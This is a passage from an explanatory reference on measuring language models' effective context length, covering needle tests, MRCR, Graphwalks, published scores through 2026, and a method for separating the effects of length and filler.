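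Unrelated filler can also lower a score, because a sentence that stands out may look like a mistake. But reluctance may not have been the whole problem. The added line also makes the model search before it answers, and Du and colleagues found that reciting the relevant text helps by itself.

In March 2024, an Anthropic engineer described a needle test in which Claude 3 Opus had to find a sentence about pizza toppings. The model answered correctly and added that the sentence looked out of place among texts on programming and startups, and might have been put there as a joke or a test. A model that notices such a mismatch can find the sentence by its oddness alone.

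Google's report on Gemini 1.5 claimed over 99% recall in inputs of up to 10 million tokens, with Paul Graham's essays as the text filler. On NoLiMa, where the filler was also easy but the question shared no words with the evidence, Gemini 1.5 Pro's effective length was 2K tokens.

### Asking for the second poem about tapirs

Once several models had near-perfect charts, the needle test could no longer separate them. Developers turned to a harder one, Multi-Round Coreference Resolution (MRCR), which Google had introduced in the Gemini 1.5 report. OpenAI later published its own version. Mai and Attia, in *HELM Long Context*, describe how it works:

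1. The tester generates a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs, and the model supplies them.
2. Some of the requests are identical, but each gets a different reply. The hardest version has eight identical requests, or needles.
3. At the end, the user asks for one of these replies by number, such as the second poem about tapirs, with a given random string in front of it.
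4. A program compares the model's output with the original reply.

The other seven replies are hard distractors. They are almost conflicting statements, but the number in the question leaves only one right answer, which avoids the flaw in Liu's river-code test. The rest of the conversation has the same format but a different subject. The number of needles stays fixed as the conversation grows, so the extra length is all filler.

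The comparison gives partial credit. If the two texts have T characters combined and M characters in matching stretches, the score is 2M/T. An exact copy scores 1, a copy of the wrong poem scores a little above 0, and any answer without the random string scores 0. The average score can therefore differ from the share of right replies the model found. If wrong poems scored 10% on average, a figure invented for illustration, an average of 78% would mean the model found the right reply about 76% of the time.

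A model that guessed by copying one of the eight replies at random, with the string in front, would still score at least 12.5%, or at least 50% with two needles. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a leaderboard of scores that developers report themselves, lists an average of 52.8% for nine models on the two-needle version at 128K, barely above the 50% minimum for guessing.

### Five scores for one model

MRCR exists in several versions, and people often quote a score without saying which one they mean. The table collects results for two models from late 2025. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, copied the figures that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic published others in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how it tested the model, and took its Gemini figures from Context Arena, an independent site. The last source is Wizwand's leaderboard, *Long Context on MRCR*.

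| Source | Needles and length | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizwand | Not stated | 89.7% | 55.4% |
| Google | 8 needles, average up to 128K | 77.0% | 47.1% |
| Anthropic | 8 needles, 128K to 256K | 45.4% | 10.8% |
| Google | 8 needles, at 1M | 26.3% | Not supported |
| Anthropic | 8 needles, 512K to 1M | 24.5% | 18.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's reported MRCR scores differ so much that the model can look nearly reliable or nearly useless at the task, depending on which score is cited. Part of the difference comes from how Google averages. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the 128K figure is a cumulative score, while the 1M figure covers only inputs of that length. The cumulative score includes shorter conversations, which are easier, so it is probably higher than the score at 128K alone.

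Claude Sonnet 4.5's 10.8% is below the score for copying one of the eight replies at random, so the model must often have failed in some way other than confusing the replies, perhaps by leaving out the random string or stopping early. It also scored higher at the longer length, which is another reason not to treat its two scores as a measure of how far back in the context it can retrieve text.

### Scores at a million tokens

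OpenAI's version with eight needles gives the longest series of comparable results. The table takes scores from the Opus 4.6 system card and from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, which also reports scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 up to 256K come from the blogger thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, and the Opus 4.7 score at a million tokens comes from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*.

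| Model | Score published | 128K to 256K | 256K to 512K | 512K to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | February 2026 | 58.5% | – | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 63.9% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.9% | – | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Spring 2026 | 79.3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

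At a threshold of 85%, GPT-6 Astra has an effective length of about a million tokens, the same as its claimed length. Willison, a developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI might have solved one of the lasting problems of long context. OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The gaps in the table matter for the other models. Claude Opus 4.6 passes at up to 256K and fails in the 512K–1M range. Its limit could lie anywhere from 256K to well past 512K, because Anthropic published no score for 256K–512K. OpenAI published scores for that range but none for shorter ones, so the two companies' figures can be compared only at 512K–1M.

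A curve can also look flat because it ends too early. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of developers' results, points out that GPT-5.2's curve stopped at 256K tokens. The decline beyond that length became visible only with GPT-5.4, which accepts a million tokens.

The length labels are also approximate. Anthropic found that some problems in the longest range came to more than a million tokens with Claude's tokenizer. It ran them using an internal setting that customers don't have, and reports that the score on just the problems that fit was within one point of the overall score. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, so its customers can't send the longest problems either.

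### How long the model may think

With the same filler and needles, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33 points lower than its predecessor at context lengths up to 256K tokens and 46 points lower at lengths up to a million. Overall, thezvi judged the new model a substantial improvement.

He attributes Opus 4.6's scores to a very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. Anthropic did give Opus 4.6 up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning in the runs reported in the table. Reasoning should help in this test, because a model can list the poems about tapirs and count them before it answers.

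But a fixed budget can't fully explain the drop, because Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% and 76.0% in the same two ranges when it set its own reasoning length at the highest effort setting. If reasoning explains the drop, Opus 4.7 probably reasoned less than Opus 4.6 did, as thezvi also suspects. Either way, measured context length depends on how much the model reasons, and a user who turns reasoning down to save money may get a much shorter context length.

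OpenAI reports the highest score each model reached at any effort setting. This is a fair way to show what a model can do, but users can infer little from it about performance at the default setting. Independent testers may get lower scores. For example, Context Arena measured 63.9% for GPT-5.2, while OpenAI had reported 70.0%.

### Easy and hard filler in the same model

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 reported results on both kinds of test. The model found a single needle at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens. On MRCR with two needles, it scored 57.2% at 128K and 46.3% at a million. At a threshold of 85%, its effective length was at least a million tokens on the first test and below 128K on the second, so the two lengths differ by a factor of at least eight.

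The filler doesn't account for all of that. In MRCR, the model must also count replies and copy out a whole poem or essay, while in a needle test it only has to retrieve one fact. A version of MRCR with neutral filler between the tapir poems would have separated the effect of the filler from the effect of the task, but OpenAI didn't publish one.

The gap has narrowed considerably since then. GPT-5, also from 2025, scored 95.2% on the two-needle test at 128K. With eight needles at a million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 25% in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% three months later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in September 2026. Scores with easy filler had been close to 100% since 2024, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because scores with hard filler improved.

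It is uncertain how far this carries over to other hard filler. OpenAI has published its MRCR problems, and any developer can generate thousands more like them for training. There is no sign that OpenAI trained on such problems, but training of this kind nearly removed the effect of length in Kuratov and colleagues' tests on BABILong. A score on a test as rigid as MRCR would be stronger evidence alongside a score on an equally difficult test in a different format.

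Progress has also been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 91.5% in the second-longest range but only 73.8% in the longest, and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse at a million tokens than the older Gemini 3 Flash.

### Following links through a graph

Graphwalks, which OpenAI published with its version of MRCR, has no filler that a tester could swap out. The input is a list of links between nodes named with random strings of digits and letters. Suppose the links are A to B, A to C, B to D and C to E. One task asks for a node's parents, meaning the nodes that link directly to it, so the only parent of D is B. The other task is a breadth-first search, in which the model starts at a given node, follows every link outward one step at a time, and lists the nodes at a given depth. From A, the nodes at depth 2 are D and E.

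The answer is a set of nodes, and the score, F1, combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the listed nodes that are right, and recall is the share of the right nodes that the model listed. If four nodes are right and the model lists five, three of them right, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

A longer input means a bigger graph. In the parents task, most of the added links are irrelevant but have the same format as the relevant ones, much like RULER's haystack of needles. In the search task, a mistake at the first step carries into every later step, and a bigger graph can also mean more nodes to follow. A lower score on longer inputs can therefore reflect the extra work as well as the length.

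Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, gives scores for Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. The older scores are from the Opus 4.6 card.

| Model | Search, 256K | Search, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9 | 25.6 | 81.0 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 41.2 | 95.1 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | – | – |
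| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | – | 97.5 |

The two tasks use the same kind of text at the same length, yet at 256K Opus 4.6 scored 34 points higher on the parents task than on the search. At a threshold of 85, it passes the first and fails the second, so whether it has an effective length of 256K depends only on the task.

These scores also show rapid progress. Mythos 5 did better on the search with a million tokens than Opus 4.6 did with a quarter as many. Opus 4.7 did so badly on MRCR, but it seems to do better than Opus 4.6 on this test. It scored 58.6 on the search with inputs that thezvi describes as 256K to 1M, while Opus 4.6's two scores over that range average 51.

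Anthropic changed the test before using it. In many problems the right answer was an empty set, and the original scoring gave 0 to a model that correctly listed nothing. Anthropic gave such answers full marks. It also reworded the search question, because some models had listed every node up to the given depth and others had listed only the nodes at exactly that depth. Both changes make the test fairer but can also raise scores, so Anthropic's figures aren't comparable with results from the original version. Half of the problems at the longer length exceed the million tokens that customers can send.

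### Tests without a haystack

Anthropic has been phasing out MRCR in favor of Graphwalks. It objects that MRCR stacks up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long inputs. This is a stronger objection to the number of copies than to hard distractors in general. People rarely make eight identical requests in one conversation, but the same kind of problem arises when someone redrafts a cover letter several times and asks to go back to the second version, or when a large program contains many nearly identical functions.

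Dropping MRCR also benefits Anthropic, because Opus 4.7 had just done badly on it. In Anthropic's favor, it published those low scores itself, and it had already left MRCR out of the card for Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 listed only one test under long context, ProgramBench. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way, without using the internet or decompiling the program. Hidden tests then compare the two programs. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program did poorly on their tests. On the rest, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%.

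The text that fills the context in this test is mostly the model's own work, such as earlier code, error messages and notes. Anthropic considers the test a strong measure of long-context coding because this text is far closer to ordinary use than a haystack of poems. The runs vary in length up to the full million tokens, but Anthropic gives a single score of 87.6% for all of them. A model may also fail a task because it can't write the code, even if it remembers what it has read. For these two reasons, the score can't be used to work out an effective context length.

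Anthropic's product page for the successor model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 14 benchmarks, none of which tests long-context retrieval. The page reports how well the model codes and reads charts, but not how its accuracy changes between 100,000 and a million tokens.

Some claims about length describe long tasks rather than the context window. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's window is one million tokens, so all of that text can't have fit in it at once. The announcement mentions that the model uses its own notes, which is a different ability from finding a sentence in a long input.

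Google describes much of its test method outside the reports themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists long context among the abilities tested and refers readers to a separate document for the details. For a padded test, those details include the number of needles, the filler and the averaging method. Together, differences in these three moved Gemini 3 Pro's score from about 25% to almost 90%.

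### The same test for ten models

Independent tests can at least use the same method for every model. In September 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched HELM Long Context, a leaderboard for ten models from five organizations. Mai and Attia built it because developers' own results were patchy. Amazon had published no long-context results for Nova Premier, which accepts a million tokens. It had tested Nova Pro and Nova Lite with Kamradt's test and a set of questions that call for summaries of stories, while Google had tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with MRCR.

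The leaderboard has five tasks, with 100 inputs each, and they cover several kinds of filler:

- RULER's two question-answering tasks, which use random passages as filler.
- Multiple-choice questions about a novel, and a summary of a novel. The text is the novel itself, with the main characters renamed so that a model can't answer from memory.
- OpenAI's version of MRCR.

The novels contain no padding, since any chapter may matter. The summary task depends on the whole text, so a model that ignored most of it would do badly. Scores for separate tasks are therefore a better guide to whether a model can read a long report than the average over all five, which mixes tests of finding one passage with tests of using a whole book.

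The inputs are short compared with the models' advertised context lengths, which ran from 300,000 to 10 million tokens. Mai and Attia capped the inputs at 128K tokens so that every model could take them, but they counted each space-separated word as one token, so the cap is about 170,000 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb. The leaderboard therefore covers less than 2% of the longest advertised length.

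## How to test length without letting the filler decide

To find out how much of a low score comes from length, a tester has to vary length and filler separately and keep everything else the same. Giving every model the same inputs, as HELM Long Context does, isn't enough, because each task has its own filler.

### Eight steps

Suppose a tester wants to know how long an input can get before a model fails to find the pass key for the north gate in it. Each of these steps prevents a particular error.

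1. Write the evidence and the question once, and use the same wording in every input. Otherwise a score may rise only because the question matches the evidence more closely.
2. Place the evidence at the same depths with every filler, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. When Li and colleagues changed only the order of the articles, one model's score moved by 14 points.
3. Trim every filler to the same number of tokens, using the model's own tokenizer. Two fillers with equal numbers of sentences or characters can differ in length.
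4. Use at least three fillers: neutral text, passages on the same topic, and statements in the same format. With neutral text alone, a model that confuses similar records will pass. With look-alikes alone, nobody can tell whether length or resemblance caused a failure.
5. Check that no distractor gives the answer or contradicts it. The first error raises scores and the second lowers them.
6. As the input grows, hold either the number of distractors or their share of the text constant, and state which.
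7. Ask the same questions with no text, with the evidence alone and with the distractors alone. This exposes questions that the model can answer from memory, can't answer at all, or can answer from the filler.
8. Publish a curve of scores for each filler, with confidence intervals. A single effective length hides both the threshold and the role of chance.

The neutral text must be visible to the model, as in Liu's tests, because masking does damage of its own.

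As the input grows, evidence can't stay at both the same relative depth and the same distance from the question. Evidence halfway through an 8,000-token input is 4,000 tokens from the question, but halfway through a 128,000-token input it is 64,000 tokens away. This doesn't affect a comparison of two fillers at the same length, but a tester comparing two lengths should state whether the depth or the distance stayed the same.

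### Checking the distractors

A passage can reveal the answer in different words. For example, it might say that the guard at the north gate dials four, eight, two, one, three. A search for "48213" would miss this, so Gao and colleagues had a model read every hard passage for reworded answers. The text might also contain a second key for the north gate. The tester can prevent this by using each gate's name only once, as Yang and colleagues did with the people in their biographies.

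Control runs catch some of what these checks miss. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about biomedicine, general knowledge and mathematics with no text, with only the distractors, and with only the evidence. If a model does better with only the distractors than with no text, some distractor probably gives the answer away. GPT-4o answered 98% of the biomedical questions correctly with only the evidence, but 77% when distractors surrounded it, so hard questions can't explain the lower score. With longer evidence among the same distractors, it scored 98%, so the size of the evidence has to stay fixed too.

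A tester can also measure how hard each distractor is. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question with one irrelevant passage and told it to decline to answer if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is 1 minus the probability that the model declines. They counted passages above 0.8 as hard, and putting one of these among four other passages lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 6 points. The distracting effect is more informative than a label such as "same-topic", but it depends on the model used to measure it.

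### Ten distractors or a tenth of the text

Ten 100-token distractors make up 10% of a 10,000-token input. To lengthen the input, the tester can add only neutral filler, or add both filler and distractors so that distractors stay at 10% of the text.

A reader could be unaffected by length but have a 0.1% chance of mistaking any given distractor for the evidence. If these mistakes are independent, the reader's score with n distractors is 0.999 to the power n.

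| Input length | Share of text taken by ten distractors | Score | Number of distractors at 10% of the text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 99% | 10 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 99% | 100 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99% | 1,000 | 37% |

Length has no effect on this reader, yet at an 85% threshold its effective length is at least a million tokens with ten distractors and 100,000 when distractors make up 10% of the text. The curve for ten distractors shows the effect of adding neutral text while the choice stays equally hard. The curve for 10% shows the effect of a growing collection of similar items, which combines the harm from extra text with the harm from extra candidates.

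A real model would probably lose accuracy on both curves. With the evidence length and margins from the earlier attention example, the attention mass on the evidence is 0.60 at 10,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it falls to 0.27 with ten distractors and to 0.015 with 10% distractors.

Published tests differ in whether the number of look-alikes grows with length. The hardest version of MRCR has eight identical requests at every length, while RULER's hardest haystack is made entirely of look-alikes, so longer versions contain more of them. A decline on RULER can therefore reflect the added look-alikes as well as the added length, which means it isn't directly comparable to a decline on MRCR.

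Holding the number of hard distractors fixed better matches a search system that passes more results to a model. Cuconasu and colleagues found that hard distractors cluster near the top of the ranking and that low-ranked passages have almost no distracting effect, so a longer list adds mostly weak distractors. Holding the share of hard distractors fixed is more realistic for a ledger that gains similar entries every month.

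### Shortening an input without cutting the answer

Some testers start with a long input and shorten it, and *Distractor-Aware Truncation* compares two ways of doing so. The first removes text from the middle, whatever it contains. The second identifies what the answer depends on, such as every fact about Mary and the milk in BABILong, and removes text only from the rest. The table shows how many points the scores changed when Arjmandi cut the inputs to a quarter of their length.

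| Benchmark | Model | Middle removed | Only filler removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | GPT-5.5 | −61.3 | +1.7 |
| BABILong | Claude Opus 4.7 | −43.3 | +0.8 |
| Graphwalks search | GPT-5.5 | −39.7 | +4.0 |
| Graphwalks search | Claude Opus 4.7 | −40.7 | −4.1 |
| MRCR | Claude Opus 4.7 | −56.5 | −6.0 |
| MRCR | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −65.5 | −11.2 |

Cutting the middle of the inputs usually removed part of what the models needed, so those results alone don't show that models need long inputs. All the facts survived in only 0.8% of the BABILong inputs, and the requested reply and its request both survived in 26% of the MRCR inputs. A quarter of the BABILong inputs had no filler, so cutting them could remove only facts. On the one-fact questions among these, Opus 4.7's score fell from 100% to 40%.

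The second method left those same inputs unchanged, so including them lowers the measured benefit of removing filler. Without them, the gains that Arjmandi reports for the two weaker Claude models on BABILong would be about a third larger.

The flat results on Graphwalks are weaker evidence that filler does no harm, because three of the four models seem to have hit a scoring ceiling. They scored between 66% and 71% at every length when only filler was missing. If Arjmandi kept OpenAI's original scoring, which gives 0 for a correct empty answer, no model could have scored much higher.

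Sonnet scored lower on MRCR after the filler was removed. Arjmandi suggests that the deleted turns carried some useful context. To also separate the effect of length from the effect of the kind of filler, the tester would have to replace the deleted text with an equal number of neutral tokens.

### Equal tokens, unequal work

Two inputs with the same number of tokens can require very different amounts of searching. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models lists of random strings, each list about 128,000 tokens long, and asked them to find the only run of five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. They then changed one property at a time.

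One change added eight decoys to the list, each a run of five strings in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. The decoys take up well under 1% of the list and were either scattered through it or placed next to the correct run. All three models in the table used high reasoning effort.

| Model | No decoys | Eight scattered | Eight next to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
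| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

Even the exact number of distractors doesn't fully describe a test. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of nearly sorted runs forms a distinctive region that leads the model to the right place. The harm from scattering the distractors also depends on the surrounding text. When the list came from real documents, Opus 4.6 fell only from 61% to 49% with scattered distractors, and GPT-5.4 scored 36% with or without them.

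In another test, they kept the list at 128,000 tokens but used shorter strings, so that it held 60,000 strings instead of 26,000. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. The choice of filler also changes how many candidates fit in a given length. A line such as "The pass key for the south gate is 90577" takes about a dozen tokens, while a Wikipedia passage might take 125. At 128,000 tokens, same-format filler would contain over 10,000 candidates and same-topic filler about 1,000. A tester should report the number of candidates as well as the number of tokens.

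The reasoning budget also needs to stay fixed. Most failures in these tests occurred because the model reached its output limit, usually 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the version without decoys rose from 62% to 92%. Its scores on the harder versions also rose but remained lower.

### Curves with error bars

A score of 85% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%, so the model's true accuracy could be above or below an 85% threshold. With 500 questions, the interval narrows to about 82% to 88%. The tester can report the longest input at which the interval is entirely above the threshold and the shortest at which it is entirely below. The effective length probably lies between the two.

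Comparisons between fillers are more precise when every filler is tested with the same questions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right when the filler is essays and 80 right when it is same-format statements, and the 80 are all among the 90. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 4 to 16 if the tester compares the answers question by question, but from about 0 to 20 if the tester treats the two sets as unrelated.

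Arjmandi used a paired bootstrap, which takes the difference in score on each question, resamples the questions with replacement 10,000 times, and averages the differences each time. The middle 95% of those averages is the 95% confidence interval. Arjmandi also corrected for the number of comparisons, because when many differences are tested, some will look significant by chance.

Running each question several times also helps. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents increasing amounts of context. The agents often solved a task at one context length, failed it at a longer one and solved it again at a still longer one. The researchers attribute this partly to random variation between runs.

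### Choosing filler for a use

Li and colleagues argue that filler should come from the search methods and agent runs that produce long inputs in practice. For the main uses that this reference has discussed, that would mean:

| Use | Filler | As the input grows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one remark in a novel | Novels, with the sentences in order | Add only more of the novel |
| Answering from search results | The system's own top results | Keep the number of hard distractors fixed |
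| Looking up a record in a ledger | Other records in the same format | Keep their share fixed |
| Editing a large program | Earlier code, logs and search results | Match the mixture in real runs |

The test has to use the real search system, including any step that reorders the results. *The Distracting Effect* (2025), which introduced the measure that Cuconasu and colleagues used, found that reordering made the irrelevant passages near the top more misleading. Leaving out that step would make the filler less misleading than what users encounter.

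### How well needle tests predict other scores

An easy test could still be useful if it ranked models in the same order as real applications. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2025) checked this in *HELMET* by comparing simple tests with five kinds of application, including summaries and questions about long documents. They used 35 models from the GPT-4o generation and inputs of 128K tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

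| Test | Long-document questions | Summaries | Average of five applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle among essays | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RULER needle among look-alikes | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| RULER, all tasks | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Questions with retrieved passages | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Finding a needle among essays was the weakest predictor, though not by much on average. Its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on one set of questions about novels, compared with 0.88 for HotpotQA, which used retrieved passages as filler. With 35 models, the 95% intervals are about 0.37 to 0.80 and 0.77 to 0.94, so even this gap is uncertain. HotpotQA also has an advantage unrelated to filler, because it tests question answering, as the questions about novels do.

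Yen and colleagues give a simpler reason for the needle test's weakness. Most models scored close to either 100% or 0% on it, and it can't rank models with the same score.

*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Its needle test used unrelated background text but was hard enough to separate the models, whose scores ranged from 5% to 74%. Across 11 open models, scores on this test correlated at 0.95 with the average of three benchmarks based on realistic tasks. Scores on the paper's other test, which included look-alikes and conflicting information, correlated at 0.94. So the test with neutral filler ranked the models just as well, provided the task was hard.

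The models ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and many tests would rank a large model above a small one. Size can't fully explain stronger correlations, though, because Oolong-synth, a benchmark of counting and aggregation, correlated at only 0.17. A correlation also shows only whether a test ranks the models in the right order. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37% on the needle test and 22% on the one with look-alikes, so the same threshold could give it two different context lengths.

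Long-context tests may predict agent performance less well. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* reports only weak correlations between agent performance and scores on HELMET, MRCR and another benchmark across ten models. *TrajLong* (2026) found that higher MRCR scores correlated with better results on web research (0.72) and worse results on two coding benchmarks. But it compared only five variants of one model, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.9 could be due to chance.

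### Whether hard distractors are realistic

One objection to hard distractors is that they understate what models can do in practice, because most of the text in many real inputs is irrelevant. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that AI agents later used only 27% of the tokens their tools returned, and never used 36% of the outputs. Invented text can also differ from what people retrieve. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compared two synthetic datasets with real search results for checking claims, and found that the synthetic datasets exaggerated features that are rare in the real results.

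Irrelevant text isn't always neutral, though. *StateTape* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) examined 403 moments when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was about to edit a program. On average, 73.4% of the tokens in its context were unnecessary for the rest of the task. Of those, 72.3% were out of date, mostly because the agent had since changed the code they showed. Outdated text therefore made up about 53% of the context. An old copy of a function is close to a conflicting statement, because it has the same name as the current version but different contents.

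That share is probably higher than in most work, because Yu and colleagues chose tasks that require many edits. They point out that a run with few edits builds up almost no outdated text. The contexts were also short, averaging 28,600 tokens after the thirtieth edit, and a language model did the labeling.

Tasks that involve less editing also produce look-alikes. In *TraceLite* (2026), 41.75% of the results an agent received while fixing software overlapped with another result in the same run, though some of these were harmless copies rather than conflicts. Cuconasu and colleagues searched with an embedding model and found at least one hard distractor in the top ten results for over 60% of questions.

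Filler made entirely of passages that resemble the target is unrealistic for testing a model that will search novels, but neutral filler alone would be just as unrealistic for testing a coding agent. The coding agent's test should include outdated code in about the same proportion as real runs.

A second objection is that some distractors would confuse people too. If a conversation contains two drafts that could both be "the second version", picking the wrong one isn't evidence that a model reads badly. Testers can have two people answer each question from the evidence and its closest distractors, and drop the question if their answers differ. Questions that use outdated code as a distractor usually pass this check if the input shows the order of the edits, because the latest edit determines which version is current.
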